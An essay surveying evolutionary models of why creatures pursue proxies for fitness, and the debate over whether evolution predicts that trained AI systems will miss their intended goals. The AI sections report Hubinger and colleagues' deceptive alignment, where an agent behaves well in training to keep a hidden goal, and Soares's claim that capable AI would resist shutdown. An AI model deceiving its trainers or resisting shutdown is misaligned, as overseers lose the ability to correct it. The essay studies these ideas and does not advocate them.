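Suppose that an agent sometimes has a steak within reach and at other times would have to hunt for one. Rejecting the steak leads to success half the time, and the agent's signal about this is again noise between 0 and 1. It sees the chance of success from accepting accurately. That chance ranges evenly from 3/8 to 3/4 when the steak is on the table, and from 1/8 to 1 when the agent has to hunt. The average is 9/16 in both cases, but hunting can be much worse than rejecting the steak, while eating one that is already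 there is at most slightly worse. The agent is therefore more likely to be right when it judges a hunt unwise than when it judges eating the steak on the table unwise. The best push towards accepting is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak on the table.

If selection could give the agent a separate taste for every situation, it would need nothing more. But suppose the pleasure of eating steak has to be the same in both situations. Selection can then set that pleasure at 1/8, which suits the hunt, and supply the other 1/4 as a penalty for refusing a steak that the agent can see and smell. This penalty is temptation, and it leaves an agent who resists worse off than one who never saw the steak. That is why someone might avoid a steakhouse even when quite sure of ordering the salad.

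On this account, the inner conflict is neither a fault nor the result of a mismatch between ancestral and modern environments. The account depends on people having been better informed about how to get food than about whether to eat it. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is likely, because a hunter can see that the herds have moved, while many years of plenty are little evidence of whether there will be a famine next year. But they offer no measurements, and in one of their own examples the push is stronger in the situation where the agent is better informed.

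The design also makes the agent easy to exploit, because the penalty responds to sights and smells that other people can supply. Samuelson and Swinkels mention a cookie shop that deliberately sends the smell of baking through the shopping mall. They also don't think every such urge is still worth following. An urge to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter suited people who faced a real risk of starving, but Samuelson and Swinkels advise resisting it now.

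### Too few offspring to learn from

The agent in this model decides once, so it has no chance to learn from its mistakes. Samuelson and Swinkels bring in learning to explain why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms, although both can kill and both can be good to eat. Suppose that each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning, and after about 700 crossings has an even chance of being dead. Suppose also that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as likely to be fatal as crossing the swamp once, but almost everyone who eats it survives, falls ill and avoids it afterwards. An inborn fear is therefore most useful against dangers that are likely to kill people before they learn to avoid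 them.

It is also hard to learn from experience when results are rare, as they are for anyone who judges a way of life by counting offspring. An individual eats every day, so one who enjoys each diet in proportion to the number of births it tends to lead to can tell which diet is better far sooner.

The individual in Robson's 2001 model, which learns by a rule of thumb, has this advantage. It faces a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two gambles with unknown odds. Each gamble pays out in consumption, and the utility of each level of consumption reflects how many offspring it is expected to produce. The individual tries the two gambles in turn and tracks how far one leads the other in total utility. Once the lead passes a fixed size, it takes the leading gamble from then on. This rule is optimal over many repetitions. Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that is optimal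 whatever the odds must produce choices that look as if they came from this utility function.

Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects to nearly every step of Robson's argument. Vromen doubts that creatures whose preferences were still evolving had enough memory to keep a running total. A simpler rule would be to stay with a gamble after a satisfying result and switch after a disappointing one. An individual following that rule might keep switching forever, in which case the right utility function would not be enough for success. Vromen concludes that Robson has really explained why cleverness is an advantage.

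The objection has some force, but birds can do something close to what Robson requires. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes elsewhere, John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor let great tits choose between two food sources, each with an unknown chance of yielding food. The birds gave up some food early on to find out which source was better, and came within 5% of the highest possible reward.

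Vromen's main objection is that Robson compares individuals who choose flexibly by a fixed utility function with automatons whose genes dictate each choice, but gives no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such automatons. One of Robson's arguments is that genes have to specify less for a utility function. With 100 foods, they would specify 100 utilities instead of the better food in each of 4,950 pairs. Vromen replies that Robson gives no reason why built-in behaviour should work by comparing pairs, and that weighing up utilities also takes effort every time.

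Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead propose a collection of specialised mechanisms for finding food, choosing mates, avoiding predators and so on. Each switches on when it receives the right kind of input. Behaviour can then be flexible without any general ability to compare options. The mechanisms produce desires that change with circumstances, rather than a fixed scale on which the individual ranks everything. Robson's converse result doesn't rule this out because, as Vromen points out, it concerns only the pattern of choices, and an automaton's choices could follow the same pattern.

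Some evidence favours a common scale. Robson and Robalino describe a 2014 experiment in which William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz offered two monkeys gambles over amounts of juice and worked out each monkey's utility curve from its choices. When juice arrived unexpectedly, the firing of dopamine neurons followed much the same curve. That supports the idea that the brain holds something like a utility, rather than merely behaving as if it did. The experiment tested only one kind of reward, though, so the brain could still have separate mechanisms for mates and predators.

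The disagreement is also narrower than Vromen's criticism of Robson suggests. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the value of refusing a steak depends on whether the steak is in sight, so what the agent wants already varies with its situation. If the rest of Vromen's criticism is right, there are many proxies to compare with fitness rather than one, and each can fail separately when it is triggered in circumstances unlike those in which it evolved.

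### Pleasure on a limited scale

All these models let utility take any value and assume that the agent can always tell which of two utilities is larger. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker dropped both assumptions in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). In their model, feelings have a maximum and a minimum, and the agent cannot reliably distinguish two very close feelings.

The two limits cause a problem only in combination, because an agent could still tell outcomes apart if it could either detect the slightest difference in utility or spread utilities as widely as necessary. With both limits, fitting every possible outcome onto a short scale makes most of them feel alike, and the agent chooses carelessly among them. The solution is to make utility rise steeply across the outcomes the agent is likely to choose between and leave it nearly flat elsewhere.

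In Robson's simple version, the agent can tell only whether an option is above or below some threshold. It picks the better of two options if they fall on opposite sides, and otherwise it guesses. It makes the fewest mistakes when the threshold is at the median value of the options, where it chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. If life improves so much that every option is above the threshold, everything feels good and the agent is wrong half the time. The threshold then has to move up to the new median to minimize mistakes again. Robson compares this to a voltmeter, which has to be set to roughly the right range before it gives a reading.

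Happiness that works like this has to adapt. Robson and Robalino simulated an agent with nine thresholds that shift slightly after each outcome, then permanently improved its prospects. Its average utility jumped, then fell back to its original level. People compare themselves with others for a similar reason, since a neighbour's success is evidence of what is attainable and therefore of where the scale should be steep.

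Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found evidence of this in monkeys in 1999. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, fired more for whichever of two rewards the monkey preferred, so a middling reward drew a stronger response when the alternative was worse than when it was better.

Adaptation doesn't reduce the agent's fitness as long as the agent still ranks its present options correctly, but it can mislead an agent that compares whole streams of rewards over time. While rewards keep rising, the thresholds lag behind, so average utility stays high. The agent may therefore value growth for its own sake, and Robson and Robalino mention a special case in which people might prefer a varying income to a comparable constant one.

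### Expecting more than one will feel

David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found in 1998 that students in Michigan expected people in California to be more satisfied with life than people in Michigan, but students in the two states were about equally satisfied. Psychologists call the utility that guides a choice "decision utility" and the utility that results from the choice "experienced utility". *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) uses Rayo and Becker's two limits to explain why these utilities might differ.

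The model's agent makes two choices in sequence, such as whether to move to California and then how to live there. Before the first choice, its utility is steepest around the total fitness that the best plan should bring. The move settles part of that total, and the steep part of the scale shifts to what the second choice can still affect, which helps the agent tell its remaining options apart. The better the first choice turned out, the higher the standard the agent then faces. On average, very good prospects turn out less pleasant than the agent expected, and very bad ones less unpleasant.

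The agent makes better choices if it doesn't foresee the shift. Suppose that investing an amount x, between 0 and 1, reduces fitness by x² now and by x² again later, through poorer health, but also adds 2x later. Total fitness is then 2x − 2x². An agent that expects its feelings to track this total invests 0.5 and gains 0.5. An agent that foresees the shift knows that its scale will adjust to whatever loss the investment causes, so it considers only the benefit, invests 1 and gains nothing. In other cases, an agent that foresees the shift has no reason to prefer any particular first choice, because it expects to end up equally happy whatever it does.

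The California study is weak support for this, because it didn't follow anyone who moved. The students may have given the weather too much weight when asked to compare two places, and that could happen without any shift in their scale of utility. The evidence is better for one of the model's assumptions, that feelings have an upper limit. When researchers electrically stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, the response grows with the stimulation at first and then levels off.

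Kahneman and others have suggested that people should learn to predict their experienced utility and choose by that instead. Robson and Samuelson reply that this could only reduce fitness, but they add that nobody is obliged to care about fitness, and that without fitness as the standard there is no obvious reason to favour either kind of utility. Their model makes the testable prediction that people who learn to foresee how fast they will get used to things will appear more patient, making larger sacrifices now for later benefits. Those sacrifices would be too large by the standard of fitness.

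## The case that evolution shows trained systems will miss their objective

The economists' models explain why selection would produce creatures that want food and sex instead of descendants, and in those models these drives mostly serve fitness well. Many alignment researchers are more pessimistic, because people kept these drives while gaining the power to satisfy them in ways that do nothing for their genes. These researchers expect something similar from AI systems once those systems can act in ways that training never covered.

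### Organisms as adaptation-executers

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) is an early statement of the idea. Yudkowsky argues that an organism carries out the adaptations it inherited rather than working out how to maximise its fitness. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and credits the essay's central phrase to Tooby and Cosmides.

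Yudkowsky's main example, which Samuelson also uses, is the taste for sugar and fat. Bread lacks the micronutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply, but taste buds respond as they always did. Yudkowsky compares them to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but that purpose existed only in the designer's mind. Taste buds had no designer and exist because a long line of ancestors liked sugar and had children, but nothing in them refers to children.

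Executing an adaptation can still involve a lot of thought. Taste buds feed into brain circuitry that makes people want more of what they have just enjoyed. Someone who wants chocolate may carefully work out an entirely new plan to get it without any change in the desire itself.

Yudkowsky goes too far in claiming that nobody with the deliberate goal of maximising fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. Refusing one from a prospective mother-in-law, for example, might reduce fitness more than eating the sugar would. The rest of the essay doesn't depend on this claim. But the example of taste buds alone can't show that machine learning will produce minds of the same kind. The argument also needs a reason why a process that selects by one standard would end up with a system that pursues another.

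### Why selection might find a proxy first

A learning algorithm scores a system's behavior, not its goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If training rewards light, a system whose goal is light and a system whose goal is pressing the button will both press it as often as they can. The delay is enough to show that the reward comes from the lamp, but it doesn't help the algorithm select between the two systems, because they earn the same score.

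A system can pass such a test with the intended goal or with any of many wrong ones, so Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most systems that do well will have a wrong goal. The number of wrong goals proves little by itself, because a learning algorithm might find some goals far more easily than others. But they argue that it would often find proxies more easily than the intended goal.

One reason training can favor a proxy is that it saves computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe would slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes the calculation unnecessary. Pursuing even an imperfect proxy can achieve more of the true objective than pursuing that objective directly, if the system uses the saved computation to make better plans. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the pressure toward proxies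 grows with the complexity of the environment, because there is more to work out and more proxies are available.

A proxy may also take less information to specify. Food and pain are closely tied to sensory signals, so a brain can recognise them with very little built in. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so selection would have had to build in a model of it, like the knowledge of vitamin A in Samuelson and Swinkels's example.

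Gradient descent and natural selection both proceed by small improvements, so the order of learning also matters. Knowing how food leads to offspring doesn't help a creature that can't yet get food. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a system to first become competent at pursuing proxies and only then, possibly, to become better aligned.

Hubinger and colleagues offer all this as informal argument, without experiments, and parts of it fit evolution better than AI. The true objective is especially hard to specify when a system can't learn about it from its input, and they acknowledge that biological evolution seems to differ from machine learning here. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, so it can form a good concept of its makers' intentions without the learning algorithm having to build one in from nothing, though it may not adopt those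 intentions as its own objective.

### How a system can look aligned

Hubinger and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how a system could do well in training while pursuing the wrong goal. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible scores well because sweeping makes floors clean. But when someone gives it a way to scatter the dust again, it does so to keep sweeping. This is side-effect alignment, since the true objective is a by-product of the proxy. A robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner cleans the floor because that is the easiest way to get dust, but stops when it finds the soil in a potted plant. This is instrumental alignment, since the true objective is a means to the proxy.

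Both are forms of proxy alignment, which also covers cases where the proxy and the true objective share a cause, as with the human sweet tooth. For most of human history, eating sugary food produced both a sweet taste and the energy that helped people survive.

A system is approximately aligned if its goal is close to the base objective but not identical, because the network can't represent the objective exactly. For instance, a robot might represent cleanliness too coarsely to distinguish a stain from the pattern on a carpet. A larger network should reduce this error, though Hubinger and colleagues think it would also be more likely to become a mesa-optimiser.

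In suboptimality alignment, a system with the wrong objective behaves well because of a mistake or limitation. For example, a robot that wants as little matter as possible to exist might clean well because it believes that cleaning destroys the dirt, and stop when it learns otherwise. More realistically, a system might know only one simple and harmless way to get what it wants, and later think of a complicated way that does harm. Better information ends the good behaviour in these cases, whereas in the foraging example based on Rayo and Robson's model, better information about local conditions never made the animal worse off.

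More training on more varied tasks should expose many of these goals, but Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception they call deceptive alignment. An agent on a small grid wants to reach corner B, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. It runs five times, and only the first two runs are training. If it goes to B in training, the algorithm changes it into an agent that wants A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the other three. The agent therefore does better by its own standard if it behaves well until training ends.

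For this to happen, the agent must care about what happens after its parameters change, know roughly what training selects for, and expect the selection to stop. Humans met something like the second condition when they worked out from evidence around them that they had evolved.

### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the argument most forcefully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In one of its stories, as retold in *IABIED Book Review*, two aliens try to predict what evolution will make humans want. One expects people to care only about fitness, and so to eat only nourishing food and have sex only to produce offspring. The other expects people to have a collection of drives that merely accompanied fitness, and to keep valuing those drives even after they understand what fitness is. The second alien is right, since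 people use contraception and eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

Yudkowsky uses ice cream to illustrate a further claim, that even someone who knows how a mind came about will struggle to predict what it will want. Aliens who knew that human taste buds respond to fat, sugar and salt might expect people to crave bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes. A 2025 essay on this example takes its title, *And it was surprisingly good*, from the verdict of a tasting, so the aliens' prediction was better than Yudkowsky's use of it suggests. They would have missed the freezing and the cream but known what kind of food people would like. Sucralose is a better example for his purposes, because to foresee it the aliens would have had to know that taste buds detect certain molecules rather than energy itself.

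AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) also mentions the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and slower to escape. The tail is another example of how hard evolution's products are to predict, but it doesn't show a creature missing evolution's objective, because fitness is measured by offspring and the tail attracts mates.

The summary and a paraphrase by the economist Robin Hanson, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), help in setting out the argument as premises:

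1. Training selects an AI by what it does. It doesn't directly set what the AI wants.
2. Many different wants would produce the behaviour that training rewards, and the AI may end up with ones that its makers didn't intend.
3. A more capable AI will have options that it lacked in training. Wants that used to lead to the same behaviour will then lead to different behaviour.
4. Becoming more capable won't bring the AI's wants closer to the intended ones.
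5. Of all the wants that an AI might end up with, only a tiny fraction would leave people alive and flourishing if a superhuman AI acted on them.
6. Nobody using anything like current methods can aim training accurately enough to hit that fraction.

The conclusion is that a superhuman AI built by such methods will almost certainly want something incompatible with human flourishing. (Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that it would get what it wanted.)

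The first two premises are enough to support the weaker conclusion that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. The third explains why people might not notice the mismatch until late. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that a small difference between what people pursued and what evolution rewarded became a big one "when we had a technological upgrade". On this account, good behaviour today is weak evidence of what an AI wants. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odd drives that happen to line up with helping will act alike in typical cases.

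But their own conclusion is far stronger: a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Only this conclusion requires premises 4, 5 and 6, which evolution supports much less well. One history can show that an outcome is possible, but not that it nearly always happens. Counting hunger, lust and fear as separate cases doesn't help, because a single process produced all of them under the same handicap, since none of the creatures it was selecting could have understood fitness.

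### Why greater ability might not improve the goal

Soares had defended the fourth premise in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects some AI eventually to generalise so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and he calls this the "sharp left turn". He predicts that its abilities will carry over to the new conditions but its alignment won't.

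His explanation is that many different minds will converge on good thinking, because quite different tasks teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and make useful plans. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every particular sum. But what a mind uses these abilities for is a "free parameter", because an unintended goal may not cause the mind any trouble, whereas bad arithmetic will cause trouble whatever the mind wants.

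Soares also expects some earlier training to stop working as an AI becomes more capable. Developers might train an AI to let people switch it off, but staying on helps it achieve almost any goal, and a more capable AI is more likely to resist shutdown for that reason. He imagines a team that trains its AI in many games and simulations, gets it to accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, and concludes that alignment was easy before the sharp left turn has happened.

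Soares's main evidence is human history. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry, and they couldn't have reasoned that they should eat to improve their fitness. Humans can, but they have used their reasoning to get more of what they already enjoyed. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their love of good food with a calculation about genes. The foraging animal in a changed world, which had a nearly perfect view of what fitness required, is a similar case.

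That animal's tastes couldn't change, though, and the human case has a similar limitation. Nobody had heard of DNA before the nineteenth century, so selection has had almost no time to favour people who understand genetic fitness and care about it. Developers can keep training an AI long after it understands what they want, and reward it for acting accordingly. That might align its goal with theirs, or it might produce the deceptive agent that behaves well until training stops. Human history is poor evidence for which of these would happen.

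Another objection, from a commenter on Soares's post, is that an AI might learn to think accurately long before it learns to pursue goals coherently (which includes avoiding shutdown), even if both abilities have a simple logic behind them. The commenter compared Soares's argument to a prediction, made before the industrial revolution, that people who could harness huge amounts of energy would soon create huge amounts of matter, because matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level. The premise is true, but making even a person-sized lump of matter takes far more energy than people can generate. The gap between an AI learning the two abilities likewise depends on quantities that are missing from Soares's general argument.

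*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision the AI will have, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

Soares acknowledges that his view is hard to test. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it. He also thinks most of the advance warning he expects has already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

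### Whether designers can choose what they get

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) tests what is left of the argument in a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir thinks he has won when he refutes the "naïve mirroring expectation", that training on a reward produces a mind that pursues that reward. Simplicia agrees that the expectation is "a really dumb idea", but she argues that people can learn which kinds of training lead to which goals and choose the training accordingly.

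Doomimir concedes part of this. He expects that the shortest program that does modular arithmetic correctly on every input up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would also be correct on larger ones. So training for a result sometimes produces it on inputs well beyond the training examples. The disagreement is about which results and which kinds of training this holds for.

Simplicia next points to selective breeding, which has given people loyal dogs and meaty livestock. If breeders selected dogs for intelligence as well as friendliness, she would expect the dogs to stay roughly friendly as they became smarter than their owners. Doomimir replies with two cases where breeding went wrong. Insects selected for small populations evolved to eat larvae instead of having fewer young, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay less.

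These failures are real, but Doomimir needs a different kind. The insect populations did get smaller, and the hens did lay more eggs than their neighbours. The breeders got what they selected for, but it was the wrong thing, which makes these cases closer to outer misalignment. Simplicia's example of dogs doesn't settle much either, because no breeder has ever produced a dog clever enough to have options its owner hadn't thought of.

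Simplicia's better argument is that training can give more guidance than evolution does. Evolution selects gene variants only by how well they spread, and many accidents determine which drives achieve that, whereas developers can specify the desired output for billions of inputs. Doomimir objects that developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever seems good to the people judging it. Simplicia replies that developers often penalise a model for straying far from what it learned by imitating human text, so a little reinforcement only steers abilities it already has. By her own reasoning, this is less reassuring for a system that gets most of its abilities from reinforcement.

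More training data alone also can't separate goals that agree throughout training. If every door is red, a million mazes provide no more evidence than a thousand about whether an agent should seek doors or red things. A maze with a blue door would help distinguish the two goals.

Doomimir measures the difficulty in bits of information. If a future that people can survive requires specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, then a goal picked at random has about one chance in 10³⁰ of being good enough. Training that supplied 90 of those bits would still leave a chance of only about one in a thousand. *IABIED Book Review* similarly defends the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares by pointing out that people can be sure a lottery ticket will lose without knowing the winning number. But a ticket holder cannot influence the draw, whereas developers choose their training in the hope of a particular result,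 so the odds depend on how much of the missing information training can supply.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest sampling training situations adversarially, so that every simpler goal eventually conflicts with the intended one and earns less reward. They expect this to become exponentially harder as the objective becomes more complex, because an objective that takes n bits to write down can have nearly 2ⁿ shorter rivals. That is too pessimistic if one situation can eliminate many rivals. If each situation eliminated half of the remaining rivals, about n situations would be enough, or 100 for Doomimir's 100 bits. The serious obstacle is that developers may be unable to stage the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity for an AI to take control, or to tell which behaviour to reward in them.

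The fifth premise is that the target is tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with another story, about intelligent birds who feel as strongly about having a prime number of stones in a nest as people do about murder. The story makes it plausible that human values are an accident of human history, but it doesn't show how close to them an AI's values must be for people to be safe. Setting that standard very high has an awkward consequence, which Hanson's title hints at. If almost any departure from present values would destroy nearly everything worth having, people should also dread the ordinary drift of human values over the coming centuries.

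Joe Carlsmith takes up this question in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where he criticises one of the book's central arguments. Davis's characters also disagree about it. Doomimir compares current alignment work to trying to recover Shakespeare's lost plays by training a simple text generator on the surviving ones. Simplicia asks how much it would matter if the reconstruction were plausible but not exactly right. In the human case, at least, one can measure how much a near miss matters by counting descendants.

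## The case that humans still serve their genes

Measured by number of descendants, humans look like one of evolution's greatest successes. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion that year, while every other species of great ape has fewer than a million members. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell uses this success to draw the opposite conclusion from Soares about the same example. He argues that alignment survived the leap in human ability.

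### A very high score

Cannell thinks Soares has criticised a detail of the design and ignored how well it performed. He doesn't claim that people calculate their genetic fitness. His measure of performance is roughly the number of copies of the genes that define a species. If a typical great ape species scores 1, Cannell puts the human score above 10,000, which is right if a typical species has fewer than about 820,000 members.

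People fear that AI will cause human extinction, which would score zero by human standards. The evolutionary counterpart would be a species whose intelligence led it to stop reproducing and die out. Cannell argues that if this happened often, there should be traces of it, such as ruined cities built by an ancient relative of the elephant, but nobody has found any.

Cannell also thinks that a mind devoted to fitness alone would have been a bad design. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a public dialogue with the critic TekhneMakre, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, too little to work out how every act will affect one's genes. Selection instead produced many overlapping drives, along with some people who consciously want a long line of descendants. Any one drive can fail in a person without endangering the species.

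The missing ruins are weaker evidence than Cannell suggests. As a commenter on his post observed, there would also be no ruins if intelligent species hardly ever arose. Humans have also had little time to fail. Cannell notes that some forms of contraception are thousands of years old, but reliable methods have been widespread for only a few generations. If every woman had one child from now on, 8.2 billion people would take about 33 generations, or more than 900 years, to dwindle to one person. Cannell reasonably objects to counting a predicted decline as evidence before it happens. But humans' success so far is not very reassuring either, because low fertility could not yet have made them fail.

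### Copies or shares

TekhneMakre first objected that Cannell was using the wrong standard. Selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the population grows. TekhneMakre gave the example of a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, even though each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less.

For example, let p be the proportion of the population that carries the gene. Suppose non-carriers average 1.1 − 0.2p surviving offspring each, and carriers average 0.05 more. While the gene is rare, the population grows by about 10% each generation. Carriers always average more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. By then the average is 0.95, and the population shrinks by 5% each generation.

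Cannell answers that groups and species compete too, which tends to suppress genes like this one. TekhneMakre replies that the great majority of selection happens among members of the same population, and most biologists would agree. A species can also become numerous for reasons unrelated to its members' goals. Another commenter proposed measuring success by total body mass, and noted that only cattle beat humans on that measure. Cattle rank that high because of farmers, so their success doesn't show whether their own drives track fitness.

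The same people can meet one of these standards and fail another. Imagine two communities of a million people each, both with plenty of food and good medicine. Couples raise an average of 2.4 children in the first and 3.6 in the second, and these averages hold in every generation. The first community grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation and the second by 1.8. After five generations, the first has about 2.5 million members and the second has about 18.9 million.

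| Yardstick | Result for the community with smaller families | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2.5 million people are alive | Aligned |
| Its own ancestors | 2.5 times as many people as at the start | Aligned |
| Share of the combined population | Down from 50% to 12% | Misaligned |
| The most it could have attained | 13% of the number it would have reached with larger families | Misaligned |

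Cannell relies on the first two rows and TekhneMakre on the last two, which explains most of their disagreement. With AI, someone who mainly fears that it will kill everyone should care most about the first row, while someone who fears that people will survive with a tiny share of what they could have had should care about the last.

### What people try to do

The two also disagree about whether to judge the species or the individual. In their dialogue, Cannell points out that in many species only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce, and that selection depends on some failing to reproduce. To him, it doesn't matter whether someone is childless because they died early or because they chose to be. TekhneMakre thinks the reason matters a great deal, because the argument about AI concerns what a mind tries to do. Nobody can learn what salmon pursue from one that a heron ate, whereas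 a healthy couple who could afford children but don't want any are much better evidence about human goals.

TekhneMakre's evidence is that few men are eager to donate sperm, and that many people who could raise children have sex but avoid conceiving. Exceptions such as serial sperm donors and Genghis Khan are rare. Cannell suggests Elon Musk as someone on course for a very high score. TekhneMakre answers that Musk could have far more children by donating sperm, so he can't be trying very hard.

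TekhneMakre regards human population growth as a by-product of technology that people developed for their own reasons. For now, the power it gave them has also led to more copies of their DNA. This argument is only partly convincing, because people wanted medicine partly to keep their children alive, which is very close to what fitness requires.

TekhneMakre concedes that evolution has no preferences about the distant future, so humans can't be misaligned with it in the way an AI could be misaligned with its makers. TekhneMakre therefore suggests the term "selection-misaligned" for a mind that came from strong selection for one thing and pursues another. Cannell still considers evolution an optimiser with a direction of its own. But TekhneMakre's revised claim doesn't need evolution to have goals, and it amounts to the weaker conclusion that Yudkowsky and Soares's first two premises support.

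Cannell argues that a population can do well by a standard even when hardly any of its members do, because individual departures from it can cancel out. He therefore expects a world with many AI systems to be safer than one in which a single system takes over. He compares a takeover by a single system to one medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that human fitness would still turn out reasonably well under that person's control.

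Averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions, though. If nearly everyone departs from the standard in the same way, a larger population doesn't help. Birth rates have fallen in every region of the world, which looks like a shared departure. AI systems trained in similar ways might share their errors too.

### Whether fitness was ever a target

Some alignment researchers reject Cannell and TekhneMakre's shared assumption that evolution selected humans for a fixed thing called fitness. They think selection acts on particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly selection favours those traits.

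Suppose that someone breeds moths for pale wings. She starts with 100 moths, of which 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. She lets all of the moths with two copies breed, three quarters of those with one copy and half of those with none. The pale variant then rises from 60% to 67.5% of the gene pool, which means that it was about 1.4 times as fit as the dark one. This figure measures how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, but she was aiming only to get pale moths and never aimed at the figure itself.

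In nature, the favoured trait can change. Dark peppered moths became common in England's industrial cities when soot gave them better camouflage, and pale ones recovered when the air cleared. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. When a few bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and thrive, but once every plant has a trunk, they all put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit.

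Applied to humans, this suggests that people's behaviour has diverged very little from what selection favoured. Selection favoured people who wanted sex, cared for their children, sought status and enjoyed stories, and people still do all of these things. Desire for sex alone was never enough to produce descendants, because babies die without care, and some hunter-gatherers limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Children survived because people also wanted to raise them, and most people still do. By this reasoning, an AI trained to care about people resembles a human shaped by selection to care about children, and its concern might last just as well.

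One reply is that a change in tactics doesn't imply a change in objective. A program that learns to play Go needs different moves against different opponents, but training always rewards it for winning. Similarly, pale wings and dark wings both spread because their bearers left more surviving offspring. Another reply is that a lasting drive can lead to unprecedented conduct. People have always feared disease, but only recently did they learn enough to eradicate smallpox. Defenders of the optimistic view answer that our ancestors would have understood and approved of the motive, so an AI that extended its drives in the same way might be welcome.

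The moth example corrects the mistake of thinking that evolution aimed at fitness the way a breeder aims at a colour. But it makes alignment too easy. If the target is whatever drives selection happened to favour, any creature that keeps its drives counts as aligned. The agent that learned to seek red things in a maze full of red doors would count too, because training had rewarded approaching red things. TekhneMakre similarly objects to Cannell that nobody can find misalignment if they choose the target after seeing the outcome. Developers have a result in mind beforehand and need to know whether a system will still produce it.

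It is also hard to say exactly what selection has favoured. It can't be the number of DNA molecules, because an animal could easily carry extra copies of its genome in every cell, and animals generally don't. A commenter on Cannell's post added that evolution up to now looks the same whether the standard is copies of DNA or copies of the same information in any form. The past therefore can't show which was the true objective, but if people someday replaced their bodies with computer simulations, they might score zero by the first standard and extremely well by the second.

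### What the birth figures show

The world's total fertility rate was about five births per woman in the 1960s. By 2024 it had fallen to 2.2, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). The rate for a given year is the number of births a woman would have if she experienced that year's birth rates at every age. Where mortality is low, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population steady in the long run. More than two thirds of the world's people live in countries below that level.

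Pew Research Center uses UN data to give 2025 fertility estimates for four of the regions below. The estimates for Asia and Oceania are from Intelpoint's *While Africa's total fertility rate remains the highest in 2025*.

| Region | Births per woman, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Africa | 4.0 |
| Oceania | 2.1 |
| Asia | 1.9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.8 |
| Northern America | 1.6 |
| Europe | 1.4 |

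The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that the world's fertility rate is already below replacement. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they put the replacement level nearer 2.2 worldwide, because more children die in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the UN expects about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. This dispute hardly matters if the concern is extinction, because both forecasts leave billions of people alive for a long time.

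Comparing people today with their ancestors gives a less favorable result than Cannell's. Human numbers barely grew for most of the species' history, so the average woman, however many children she bore, must have had only slightly more than two who lived to have children of their own. Women today average 2.2 births, and most of those children survive, so they have about as many surviving children as their distant ancestors did and considerably fewer than their grandparents did. Humanity owes its enormous size largely to the period in between, when death rates had fallen but birth rates hadn't yet caught up.

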